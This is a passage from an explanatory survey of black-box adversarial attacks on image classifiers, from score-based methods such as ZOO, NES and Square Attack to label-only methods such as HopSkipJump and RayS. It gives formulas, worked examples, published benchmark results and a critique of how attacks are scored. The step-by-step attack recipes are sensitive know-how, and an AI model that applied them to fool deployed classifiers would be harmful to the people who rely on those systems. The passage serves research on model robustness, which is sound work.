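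Contract and Conquer performed well as an ordinary attack in the published tests. Against a ResNet-50 that returned only labels, it succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images with an average L∞ distance of 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, the closest competitor. These distances appear to be on a scale twice as large as the one used for δ, since Square Attack ran with a budget of 32/255, or 0.125, but has a reported distance of exactly 0.250. If so, Contract and Conquer's average distance was about 20/255, roughly five times the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. It was not always the best in L2. Against a vision transformer, Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), an attack designed for transformers, also succeeded on every image, with a smaller average distance (38.8 compared with 49.3) and about a third fewer queries.

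## How can a model be attacked through its output scores alone?

A score-based attack sends altered images to the target model and uses the returned class scores to choose the next alterations. It needs neither the target's weights nor a surrogate model. Its main drawback is that it needs many queries, which a service may charge for, limit or flag as unusual.

Most services return probabilities instead of logits, but an attacker can still compute the margin loss from two probabilities if the service does not round them too coarsely. The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ.

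### Estimating a gradient from queries

If the attacker changes one pixel value slightly in each direction and compares the losses, the difference gives the slope for that value:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This is a finite-difference estimate. For the earlier linear classifier with margin 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.3, at the point (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), raising a by 0.01 gives a margin of 0.62 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.58. The estimated slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, which is exactly the coefficient of a.

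An attacker who sees only the output scores can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and then lowering each input value and comparing the two scores, which takes two queries per value. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million. Comparing the score of each altered image with that of the unaltered one takes only 150,529 queries per gradient, but the estimate is less accurate.

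*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this approach workable by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. The attack minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective, using log-probabilities in place of logits. At each iteration it picks 128 coordinates at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes and updates only those coordinates. For ImageNet, it searches for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image, which leaves 3,072 numbers to optimise. If progress stalls, the attack moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions where the perturbation has changed most.

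On CIFAR-10, untargeted ZOO succeeded on every image with a mean L2 change of 0.200, close to the 0.180 of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. Against Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's. Each of these attacks could run for at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. In one deliberately hard targeted case, turning a bagel into a grand piano, the first success came after about 3.9 million queries. That attack failed without the gradual move to finer grids.

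ZOO's probes are also too small for a service that accepts only ordinary image files. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, about a fortieth of one step in an 8-bit image, and rounding would erase a change that small.

### Random probes and prior knowledge

Changing every pixel at once in a random direction u reveals the slope along u, which depends on the whole gradient. Multiplying each measured slope by its direction and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this method, a form of natural evolution strategies (NES):

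ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ ( L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ) )·uᵢ

Each of the n directions uᵢ is Gaussian noise, σ sets the probe size, and computing the sum takes 2n queries. The attack then runs PGD using the sign of ĝ in place of the sign of the real gradient.

A single probe gives little information about the gradient. In the linear example, the margin rises by 0.5 per unit along (1, 1, −1), which suggests a gradient of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), but only the first sign is right. In d dimensions, an estimate from n random directions has a cosine of about √(n/d) with the true gradient, as long as n is much smaller than d. For 50 directions and 150,528 input values, the cosine is about 0.018. An L2 step along this estimate changes the margin by only about 2% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient, so NES has to take many steps.

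NES needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, according to Ilyas and colleagues. With random target classes and an L∞ budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Part of the reduction comes from an easier goal, because NES only has to keep the perturbation within a fixed budget, while ZOO tries to minimize it.

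Some services return scores for only the top few classes, so the target class may not appear. Ilyas and colleagues handle this by starting from an image of the target class and gradually making it more like the original image, while keeping the target class in the visible list. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of images when the attacker could see only the top class and its probability, and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

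Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved in *Prior Convictions* that NES is close to the best possible estimator when nothing is known about the gradient in advance. But an attacker does have some prior knowledge, because gradients at successive steps of an attack typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, which makes the last estimate a good starting point for the next. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate one value per tile in each colour channel. With 4×4 tiles, a 224×224 colour image needs 9,408 values instead of 150,528.

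Their attack uses bandit optimisation, which learns from the outcome of each choice without seeing what the other choices would have given. It stores an estimate v of the gradient, with one entry per tile. In each round, it creates two versions of v by adding and subtracting the same random direction, and tests each with one query. It then moves v towards the version that raises the loss more, moves the image a step along the updated v, and carries v into the next round.

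The guess at the gradient does not need to be very accurate. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. At a budget of 0.05, this fooled the network on more than 60% of the images.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also skip the gradient and simply keep any change that helps. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, propose an attack of this kind, SimBA, which fits in under 20 lines of code:

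1. Choose a set of directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1.
2. Pick one at random that the attack has not used yet, and add ε times that direction to the image.
3. If the correct class's probability falls, keep the change. If not, try subtracting it instead.
4. If neither helps, discard the direction. Repeat until the label changes.

SimBA averaged 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update because the first sign it tried was often right. Its step directions are perpendicular, so T accepted steps give an L2 change of exactly √T·ε before any clipping of pixel values, where ε is the size of each step, not the total budget. With the published step size of 0.2, the L2 change reaches 5 after 625 accepted steps.

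The directions can be single pixel values or smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT). On a ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a low-frequency wave lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the directions sampled, compared with 73% for single pixels. The median untargeted attack took 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. However, restricting the search to low frequencies can exclude the changes needed to fool the model on some images. In targeted attacks, the wave version still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image.

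Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, search for only the signs of the gradient, since an L∞ step needs nothing else. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a random list of signs and flips all of them, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, undoing any flip that lowers the loss.

Suppose the true gradient is (3, −1, −2, −4) and the attack starts with the signs (+, +, +, +). The slope in that direction is 3 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −4. Flipping all four signs raises the slope to 4, and flipping the first two back raises it to 8, so the attack keeps both changes. It next tries flipping the last two signs together, then the first sign alone, and rejects each flip because it lowers the slope. Flipping the second sign raises the slope to 10, the maximum. When the attack flips a group of signs, values with larger gradients have more influence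 on whether it keeps the flip.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete pass does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method if finite differences approximate the slopes well. For a 224×224 colour image, the theorem allows 524,288 queries, more than a full finite-difference gradient takes. In practice, the attack is efficient because it finds an adversarial example long before the pass is complete, so the guarantee explains little of that efficiency.

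### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves. Their attack works well because of the kind of change it proposes. The L∞ version runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random, clip the result to valid pixel values and query the target.
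2. Take the current side length h from a fixed schedule and choose a random position for an h×h square.
3. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount, and clip again.
4. Query the target. If the margin loss has fallen, keep the new square. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

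The schedule starts with a square that covers a share p of the image. For a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and it stretches or compresses the schedule for other limits. The side length is √(p·w²) for an image w pixels wide, rounded to a whole number. With p at 5% and w at 224, the sides are:

| Iterations | Share of pixels | Side of square |
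|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10–50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50–200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200–1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000–8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| After 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Large squares make big changes early, and small ones refine the result later, much as a shrinking step size does in PGD. The initial share p is the only setting, and it hardly needs tuning. On a ResNet-50, every value from 1.25% to 40% kept the mean below 140 queries and the median below 20. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (Wang, 2022) tried other schedules and found little improvement. Placing 16 squares at each step instead of one raised the mean number of queries on Inception-v3 from 218 to 431.

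### Why corners and squares save queries

Square Attack changes every value in the image by exactly ε, except where the result is clipped at 0 or 1, so the perturbation is always at a corner of the permitted L∞ region. The best perturbation for a linear classifier is also at a corner, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that successful L∞ perturbations on deep networks usually are too. Staying at the corners leaves only two options for each value and means that every trial uses the full perturbation budget. Square Attack can also overwrite a bad square later, whereas SimBA builds up its perturbation in small steps and can't undo a bad one because it never uses a direction twice.

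The shape of the changed region matters because a convolutional network's first layer applies small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. A filter can respond most strongly when the attack has changed every pixel under it. For a given number of changed pixels, a square has the most positions where the whole filter fits inside the changed region. With 36 changed pixels and a 3×3 filter, a 6×6 square has 16 such positions, a 3×12 rectangle has 10, and scattered pixels may have none. This argument covers only the first layer of a convolutional network, so it doesn't carry over directly to a vision transformer that cuts the image into fixed patches.

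Using one sign per colour channel exploits the similarity between neighbouring gradients. If every gradient value in an h×h block is 1, changing every pixel by 2ε with the same sign shifts the loss by 2εh². If each pixel gets a random sign instead, most of the changes cancel and the shift is only about 2εh. When h is 50, using a single sign makes the shift about 50 times larger.

Experiments on the ResNet-50 support these choices. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square reduced the average to 153, and using one sign per channel reduced it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

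In the L2 version, all the pixels share one perturbation budget. The attack starts with a 5×5 grid of tiles, each with two strong centres of opposite sign that fade outwards. At each step, it picks two square windows at random and removes the perturbation from one. It uses the freed budget to strengthen the other, where it also mixes in a new pattern of the same kind. The perturbation's total L2 length stays at ε except for what clipping removes, which the next step can reuse.

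### What the convergence result proves

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search. It assumes a smooth loss, no projection back into a permitted region, and random updates that average to zero, with sizes proportional to 1/√T for a run of T steps. The updates must also have, on average, some minimum overlap with any possible gradient direction. Under these assumptions, the smallest expected gradient length during the run falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, so the search approaches a point where the loss is flat, though that point may not be an adversarial example.

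The overlap condition fails for the actual L∞ attack. Suppose the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern. A 2×2 square with a single sign always covers two of each, so its overlap with the gradient is zero. The condition holds if every pixel in the square gets its own random sign, but that version needed about twice as many queries on average. The single-sign version relies on real gradients being smoother than a chessboard, which has been observed for images and networks but not proved.

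### Results on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image and using perturbation budgets of 0.05 in L∞ and 5 in L2. The comparison includes DFO, an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts a fixed grid of tiles. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Norm and attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
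|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: Bandits | 96.6%, 957, 218 | 98.6%, 727, 136 | 98.0%, 394, 36 |
| L∞: DFO (diagonal) | 97.7%, 424, 20 | 98.8%, 417, 20 | 99.5%, 211, 2 |
| L∞: SignHunter | 99.0%, 471, 95 | 99.9%, 129, 39 | 99.7%, 95, 43 |
| L∞: Square Attack | 99.7%, 197, 24 | 100.0%, 73, 11 | 100.0%, 31, 1 |
| L2: Bandits | 90.2%, 1,486, 660 | 93.2%, 939, 392 | 89.8%, 511, 196 |
| L2: SimBA (DCT) | 64.5%, 651, 564 | 87.3%, 582, 467 | 92.1%, 452, 360 |
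| L2: Square Attack | 92.9%, 1,100, 385 | 99.3%, 616, 170 | 99.2%, 377, 109 |

The paper's main claim is that Square Attack needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter in L∞. The figures support this, with ratios of 2.4 on Inception-v3, 1.8 on ResNet-50 and 3.1 on VGG-16. DFO had a lower median than Square Attack on Inception-v3 (20 queries versus 24), but it failed more often and its mean was more than twice as high.

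Square Attack's median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the initial stripes alone, before any search, fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded. That result depends as much on the network as on the attack. All three targets are ordinary convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015, and the L∞ budget is about three times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. These query counts are therefore a poor guide to how many queries an attack would need against adversarially trained models or transformers.

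Square Attack also performed best in Wang's smaller test on the same architectures. It averaged 217, 78 and 31 queries, close to the published figures, while NES averaged 1,763, 1,335 and 918. Results for the bandit attack varied more between papers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found an error in its released code, which selected the images to attack without first scaling them as the network required. After they fixed it, the attack's failure rate on VGG-16 under the L∞ constraint fell from the published 8.4% to 2.0%.

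### Why query averages mislead

The average query count over successful attacks excludes the images on which an attack failed, which are usually the harder ones. An attack that fails on these images can therefore appear to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them. In L2 attacks on Inception-v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack all broke, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

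The tests in *Prior Convictions* show the same effect in L∞:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean over its own successes | Mean over images NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, previous gradient only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, previous gradient and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The bandit attack without tiles seems slightly worse than NES when judged on the images it broke itself, but it needed 30% fewer queries on the images that NES broke. Ilyas and colleagues state that the full bandit attack was five times as efficient as NES in L2 on those images, but their reported means of 2,938 queries for NES and 999 for the bandit attack give a factor of 2.9.

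Comparing attacks only on images that they all broke is fairer, but it ignores the extra images that the better attack can break, and adding another attack can change the set. An evaluator can instead count each failure as using the full query limit. With a limit of 10,000, NES then averages about 3,570 queries per image and the bandit attack without tiles about 2,730. These averages depend on the limit, since a higher limit adds more queries for each failure.

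The median over all attacked images avoids this problem if the attack breaks more than half of them, because a failure only has to be ranked as needing more queries than any success. Guo and colleagues also prefer the median because a few very long runs can dominate the mean. A curve of success rate against the number of queries gives the most information, because it shows which attack is best at any query budget.

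### Adding a surrogate's gradient

An attacker who has a surrogate can use its gradient to choose better queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) introduced the prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF), which tilts the random probes towards the surrogate's gradient. If v is that gradient scaled to length 1, each probe is

u = √λ·v + √(1−λ)·r

where r is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. With λ = 0, the attack ignores the component along v. With λ = 1, it tests only the surrogate's direction. The best value depends on the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which the attack first estimates with a few queries. It then measures the slope along each probe on the target and combines the results as NES does. In the ImageNet tests that *Back in Black* (2021) describes, the surrogate was a ResNet-152.

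By the earlier formula, an estimate from n random directions has a cosine of about √(n/d) with the true gradient, so a surrogate whose gradient has cosine α can replace about α²·d random directions. On a 224×224 colour image, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 replaces about 1,500 directions at every step, but one with a cosine of 0.01 replaces only 15. An attacker who already estimates one value per 4×4 tile gains less from a surrogate, which replaces about 94 directions if its cosine is still 0.1 in this smaller space. The query savings from tiling and from a surrogate therefore don't simply multiply.

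*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) introduced a later attack, GFCS, which searches as SimBA does but uses surrogate gradients as its directions. The paper also tested whether a fixed set of directions extracted from gradients would work as well as gradients computed for the particular image. The fixed directions worked clearly better than single pixels and the main patterns of variation in the images, but no better than low-frequency waves, which require no surrogate. This suggests that a surrogate is most useful for providing gradients specific to the image under attack.

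Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts leave out the computation needed to train a surrogate, which is especially large for ImageNet. The objection is weaker when a suitable public model can serve as the surrogate.

The surrogate's architecture probably also affects how many queries the attacker saves. In tests by Wang and colleagues, momentum attacks made on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 57.9% of images, but the transformer ViT on only 14.5%. Transfer rates do not directly measure gradient alignment, but these results suggest that a transformer surrogate would save more queries against a transformer than a convolutional one would.

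## How can a model be attacked through its predicted label alone?

A decision-based attack uses only the label that the target returns for each query. Small changes to the image shift the class scores but almost never change the label. In the earlier finite-difference example, raising or lowering *a* by 0.01 leaves the label correct, so the estimated slope would be zero. A small change gives information only when the image is close enough to the decision boundary for the change to move it across.

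Most decision-based attacks start with an image the model already misclassifies, even if it looks nothing like the original. They then move it closer to the original while keeping the predicted label wrong, which makes them minimum-norm attacks.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they present as the first effective attack of this kind on ImageNet-sized problems. It works as follows:

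1. Draw images of random noise until the target gives one a wrong label. For a targeted attack, start from an image of the target class.
2. Move the image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and query the target.
3. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one.
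4. Adjust the sizes of the two moves and repeat from step 2.

On a flat boundary, about half of random sideways moves stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary curves noticeably over that distance, so the attack shortens the sideways move. If half or more succeed, the attack lengthens it. The inward move shrinks as the image nears its closest point, and the attack ends when that move is close to zero.

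On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median L2 change was about a third smaller than the Carlini-Wagner attack's and about 15% larger than DeepFool's. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack at its default settings, and it was probably a weak baseline here, since Carlini and Wagner had found DeepFool's changes nearly three times as large as their own on ImageNet. The Boundary Attack also used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 37 gradient computations.

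The attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. Brendel and colleagues found that its changes to the input were larger on defensively distilled networks than on ordinary networks, by about 8% for MNIST and about 50% for CIFAR-10. They call the sizes fairly similar, which understates the difference for CIFAR-10, but the attack still worked on distilled networks where the fast gradient sign method failed completely.

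### Turning labels into distances

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) replaces the label with g(θ), the distance from the original input to the first wrong label along a direction θ. A binary search can measure g(θ) from labels alone, and a small change in θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly. The paper's Opt Attack minimises g by estimating its gradient from 20 random changes to θ at a time.

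Each measurement of g needs its own binary search, so estimating the gradient takes many queries. However, Cheng and colleagues proved that the method converges to a point where g is flat if g is smooth and the searches are accurate enough. The method also works on models that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a move that it rejects. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed to use those answers too, combines many labels into an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The L2 version has these steps:

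1. Find an image with a wrong label. An untargeted attack blends noise into the original until the label changes, and a targeted attack takes an image of the target class.
2. Search the straight line between that image and the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the interval is less than a fraction θ of the line. Call the end with the wrong label x.
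3. Send B probes x + δu_b, where each u_b is a random direction of length 1. Set φ_b to +1 if the probe gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one.
4. Combine the answers into an estimate ĝ of the normal.
5. Move x along ĝ by a step ξ, further into the wrong-label region. If the label there is correct, halve ξ and try again.
6. Return to step 2 with the new image.

The estimate is

ĝ = (1/(B−1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄)·u_b

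where φ̄ is the mean of the φ_b. Directions that lead to a wrong label count positively, directions that lead back to the correct label count negatively, and their sum tends to point across the boundary.

The binary search stops slightly inside the wrong-label region, so more than half of the probes return +1, and subtracting φ̄ corrects for this surplus. Without the subtraction, the surplus would add an average of random directions to the estimate, which is noise. If all the probes returned +1, for example, the uncorrected sum would point in a random direction, while the corrected sum would be zero. Chen and colleagues proved that the subtraction lowers the variance when the expected value of φ exceeds about 1/√B. With B = 100 probes, that means a split more uneven than about 55 to 45.

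The probe radius δ has to be small enough that the boundary's curvature doesn't change the probes' labels much, but large enough for the probes to reach the boundary. In d dimensions, a random probe moves only about δ/√d along the boundary's normal, so δ has to be about √d times the gap that the binary search leaves. For L2, Chen and colleagues set the search tolerance θ to d^(−3/2), which makes δ equal to the current distance divided by d. A binary search to this tolerance takes about 26 queries for a 224×224 colour image.

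The number of probes grows as 100√t, where t is the round, so the estimate becomes less noisy with each round. On ImageNet, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds and 20,000 for a little over 40. The step ξ starts at the image's current distance from the original divided by √t, so it shrinks as the image approaches the original and as the rounds go on. In a test on a CIFAR-10 network, this rule beat fixed steps and two other rates of decay. A grid search over step sizes used extra queries early on but eventually did about as well.

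For the L∞ norm, the attack moves along the sign of the gradient estimate ĝ. It then searches back towards the original image by clipping each pixel to a shrinking range around its original value.

### One round in two dimensions

Let a and b be the changes made to two pixel values, so the original image is at (0, 0), and suppose the label is wrong whenever 0.6a + 0.8b exceeds 0.25. The boundary is then a straight line with normal (0.6, 0.8). Its closest point to the original is (0.15, 0.2), at a distance of 0.25, and the nearest adversarial examples lie just past that point.

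The attack starts at (0.5, 0), where the label is wrong, and a binary search towards the original ends at about (0.417, 0). It then sends four probes:

| Direction u | Label | φ | φ − φ̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Wrong | +1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | Wrong | +1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Wrong | +1 | 0.5 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | Correct | −1 | −1.5 |

The mean φ̄ is 0.5. The weighted sum is (1.4, 1.8), with direction (0.61, 0.79), about one degree from the true normal. With plain ±1 weights, the sum would be (1.2, 2.4), about ten degrees off.

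In the first round, the step equals the current distance, 0.417, and moves the image to (0.67, 0.33). The label there is wrong, so the step doesn't need to be halved. The search back towards the original reaches the boundary at (0.25, 0.12), which reduces the distance to 0.281. A second round with an equally good estimate would reduce it to about 0.26.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues proved that the L2 updates converge to a stationary point, where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Such a point may be closer to the original than its neighbours without being the closest overall. The proof also assumes a two-class problem, a smooth margin and access to the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't have. It covers steps that shrink as t^(−q) with q strictly between ½ and 1, which excludes the attack's own choice of ½.

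A separate theorem shows that, at an exact boundary point, the expected direction of the estimate approaches the true normal as δ approaches zero. This result doesn't bound the error of a single estimate, and neither theorem gives the number of queries the full attack needs.

### Results against the earlier attacks

The table gives the median distances that Chen and colleagues report for each attack after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, in that order. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and the two CIFAR sets, and 100 from ImageNet. The target was a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet for the other datasets.

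| Norm and goal | Dataset | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, untargeted | MNIST | 6.14, 5.45, 1.50 | 6.79, 3.76, 2.07 | 2.46, 1.67, 1.48 |
| L2, untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 2.78, 2.34, 0.27 | 2.07, 0.77, 0.29 | 0.56, 0.21, 0.13 |
| L2, untargeted | CIFAR-100 | 1.34, 1.12, 0.10 | 1.20, 0.41, 0.14 | 0.20, 0.08, 0.06 |
| L2, untargeted | ImageNet | 36.86, 31.95, 2.71 | 33.60, 13.91, 5.26 | 9.75, 2.30, 0.84 |
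| L2, targeted | ImageNet | 87.49, 82.91, 40.92 | 84.38, 71.83, 53.78 | 71.99, 38.79, 10.95 |
| L∞, untargeted | ImageNet | 0.262, 0.234, 0.030 | 0.287, 0.271, 0.248 | 0.057, 0.017, 0.007 |

HopSkipJump had the smallest median distance in every setting tested. Its lead depends on the query limit, and on MNIST it almost disappears by 20,000 queries. The L∞ results somewhat overstate its advantage, because the Boundary Attack was designed for L2. Targeted attacks on ImageNet still needed many queries. HopSkipJump's distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack averages 0.96.

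Of the two older attacks, Opt Attack was ahead at 5,000 queries in the untargeted L2 tests, and the Boundary Attack was ahead at 20,000. Cheng and colleagues had earlier found Opt Attack ahead on ImageNet at much larger budgets, with a mean distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. Both means are worse than the Boundary Attack's median of 2.71 after only 20,000 queries in the later tests. A mean gives more weight to difficult images than a median does, but a gap this wide suggests that the settings also differed.

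Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against defended models on MNIST. Within an L∞ distance of 0.3, it fooled a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Against an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, it succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for an iterative gradient attack. This left the network with 87.58% accuracy, slightly below the 88.21% that Gowal and colleagues reached with 1,800 restarts of PGD. But if the test used 1,000 images, as the main comparison did, the standard error is about one point, too large to show which attack is stronger.

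### Probing in fewer dimensions

HopSkipJump's random probes point in all directions, and most of the answers say little about the normal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, restricted the probes to a space of n dimensions out of the image's d and derived the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal:

c · ρ · √(B/n)

Here ρ is the share of the true gradient's length that lies in the smaller space, and c is a constant, about 0.8 in high dimensions. With 100 probes and all 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is 0.02. An estimate from 100 exact slopes would have a cosine of 0.026, so a label at the boundary is not much less informative than a score.

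QEBA uses 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total. A random subspace of this size would not help, because it would contain only about a quarter of the gradient's length. Li and colleagues measured a share (ρ) of 0.5 with a well-chosen subspace. They say this raises the cosine to about 0.06, which would triple it, but their formula gives 0.04, which only doubles it.

The three subspaces tested were enlarged low-resolution noise, low-frequency waves, and the main components of gradients from five other networks. The table gives the share of 50 targeted ImageNet attacks on a ResNet-18 that reached a mean squared error of 0.0001, an L2 distance of about 3.9.

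| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| QEBA, low resolution | 8% | 32% | 70% |
| QEBA, low frequency | 6% | 30% | 66% |
| QEBA, gradient components | 4% | 20% | 68% |

The low-resolution version did slightly better with 10,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 20,000. The subspace of gradient components did no better than the other two, although finding those components requires gradients from other models.

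### Searching along circles and triangles

Some attacks avoid probes by using the geometry of a flat boundary. In a plane that contains the original and the current boundary point, they search along a circle whose diameter is the line between those two points. If the boundary is a straight line in that plane, the circle crosses it again at the boundary's closest point to the original, because lines from the two ends of a diameter to any other point on the circle meet at a right angle. In the two-dimensional example, a search along the circle from (0.417, 0) would find (0.15, 0.2) without estimating the normal.

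SurFree searches along such a circle in randomly chosen planes. In a real image, a random plane usually contains very little of the normal, so each plane allows only a small improvement. CGBA, published in 2023, also follows a semicircle, but it first estimates the normal from random probes and then chooses a plane that contains it. It therefore still uses queries to estimate a gradient direction.

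Triangle Attack, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, allows other angles. The original, the current example and the next one form a triangle with an angle β at the original and an angle α at the next example. By the law of sines,

new distance / old distance = sin(α + β) / sin α

With α at 90° and β at 30°, the new image is 13% closer to the original. Raising α to 100° makes it 22% closer, but also makes the classifier more likely to label it correctly. The attack therefore raises α after a success and lowers it by less after a failure. In each plane, it first tries a small β on both sides and stops searching that plane if neither produces a wrong label. Otherwise, it searches for the largest β that still produces one.

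Triangle Attack picks its planes from the lowest 10% of image frequencies, and Wang and colleagues report very poor results from searching the pixels directly. They also drop the requirement that each image lie on the decision boundary, because moving an image there takes queries. On five ImageNet models, they report a much higher success rate within 1,000 queries than six earlier decision-based attacks. *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* (2024) revises the theory and extends the method with reinforcement learning.

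### Faster ray searches

*Sign-OPT* (2019) kept Opt Attack's objective but needed only one query to compare two directions. To test whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker queries the image moved by the current best distance along it. If the label is wrong there, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction. The label reveals the sign of the change in g but not its size.

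RayS, which *Back in Black* dates to June 2020, applies a similar test to L∞. It considers only directions in which every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, so it chooses signs and needs no gradient. Like SignHunter, it flips the signs of large blocks first and smaller ones later. Suppose the earlier linear classifier's three inputs start with the signs (−, +, +), a direction that reaches the boundary at 0.24. Flipping the last sign still gives a wrong label at 0.24, so RayS runs a binary search and finds the boundary at 0.171. Flipping the first sign instead gives the correct label at 0.24, so RayS rejects that direction after one query.

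Researchers are still developing ray search. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) estimates the gradient of g from a mixture of surrogate gradients and random directions, much as P-RGF does with scores. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the optimisation and adds surrogates in a second version. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses diversity to choose the directions for targeted attacks.

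Targeted attacks often start far from the boundary point closest to the original image. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) argues that using gradient estimates and boundary geometry at that stage wastes queries, because many moves towards the original would keep the target label without them. Its attack first changes the image directly, including patch by patch with the help of edges, and then uses a geometric method to refine the result.

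### Scoring at a fixed budget and query limit

A decision-based attack has an image with a wrong label from its first step, so its success rate means little without a limit on distance from the original image. Li and colleagues report a 100% success rate for QEBA without such a limit. As with any minimum-norm attack, the evaluator counts a success if the closest adversarial example found is at most ε from the original, but must also fix the number of queries allowed per image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) likewise counts an attack as a failure if it finds no valid example within its query budget.

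If the test includes only images that the classifier first labelled correctly, then

accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − success rate)

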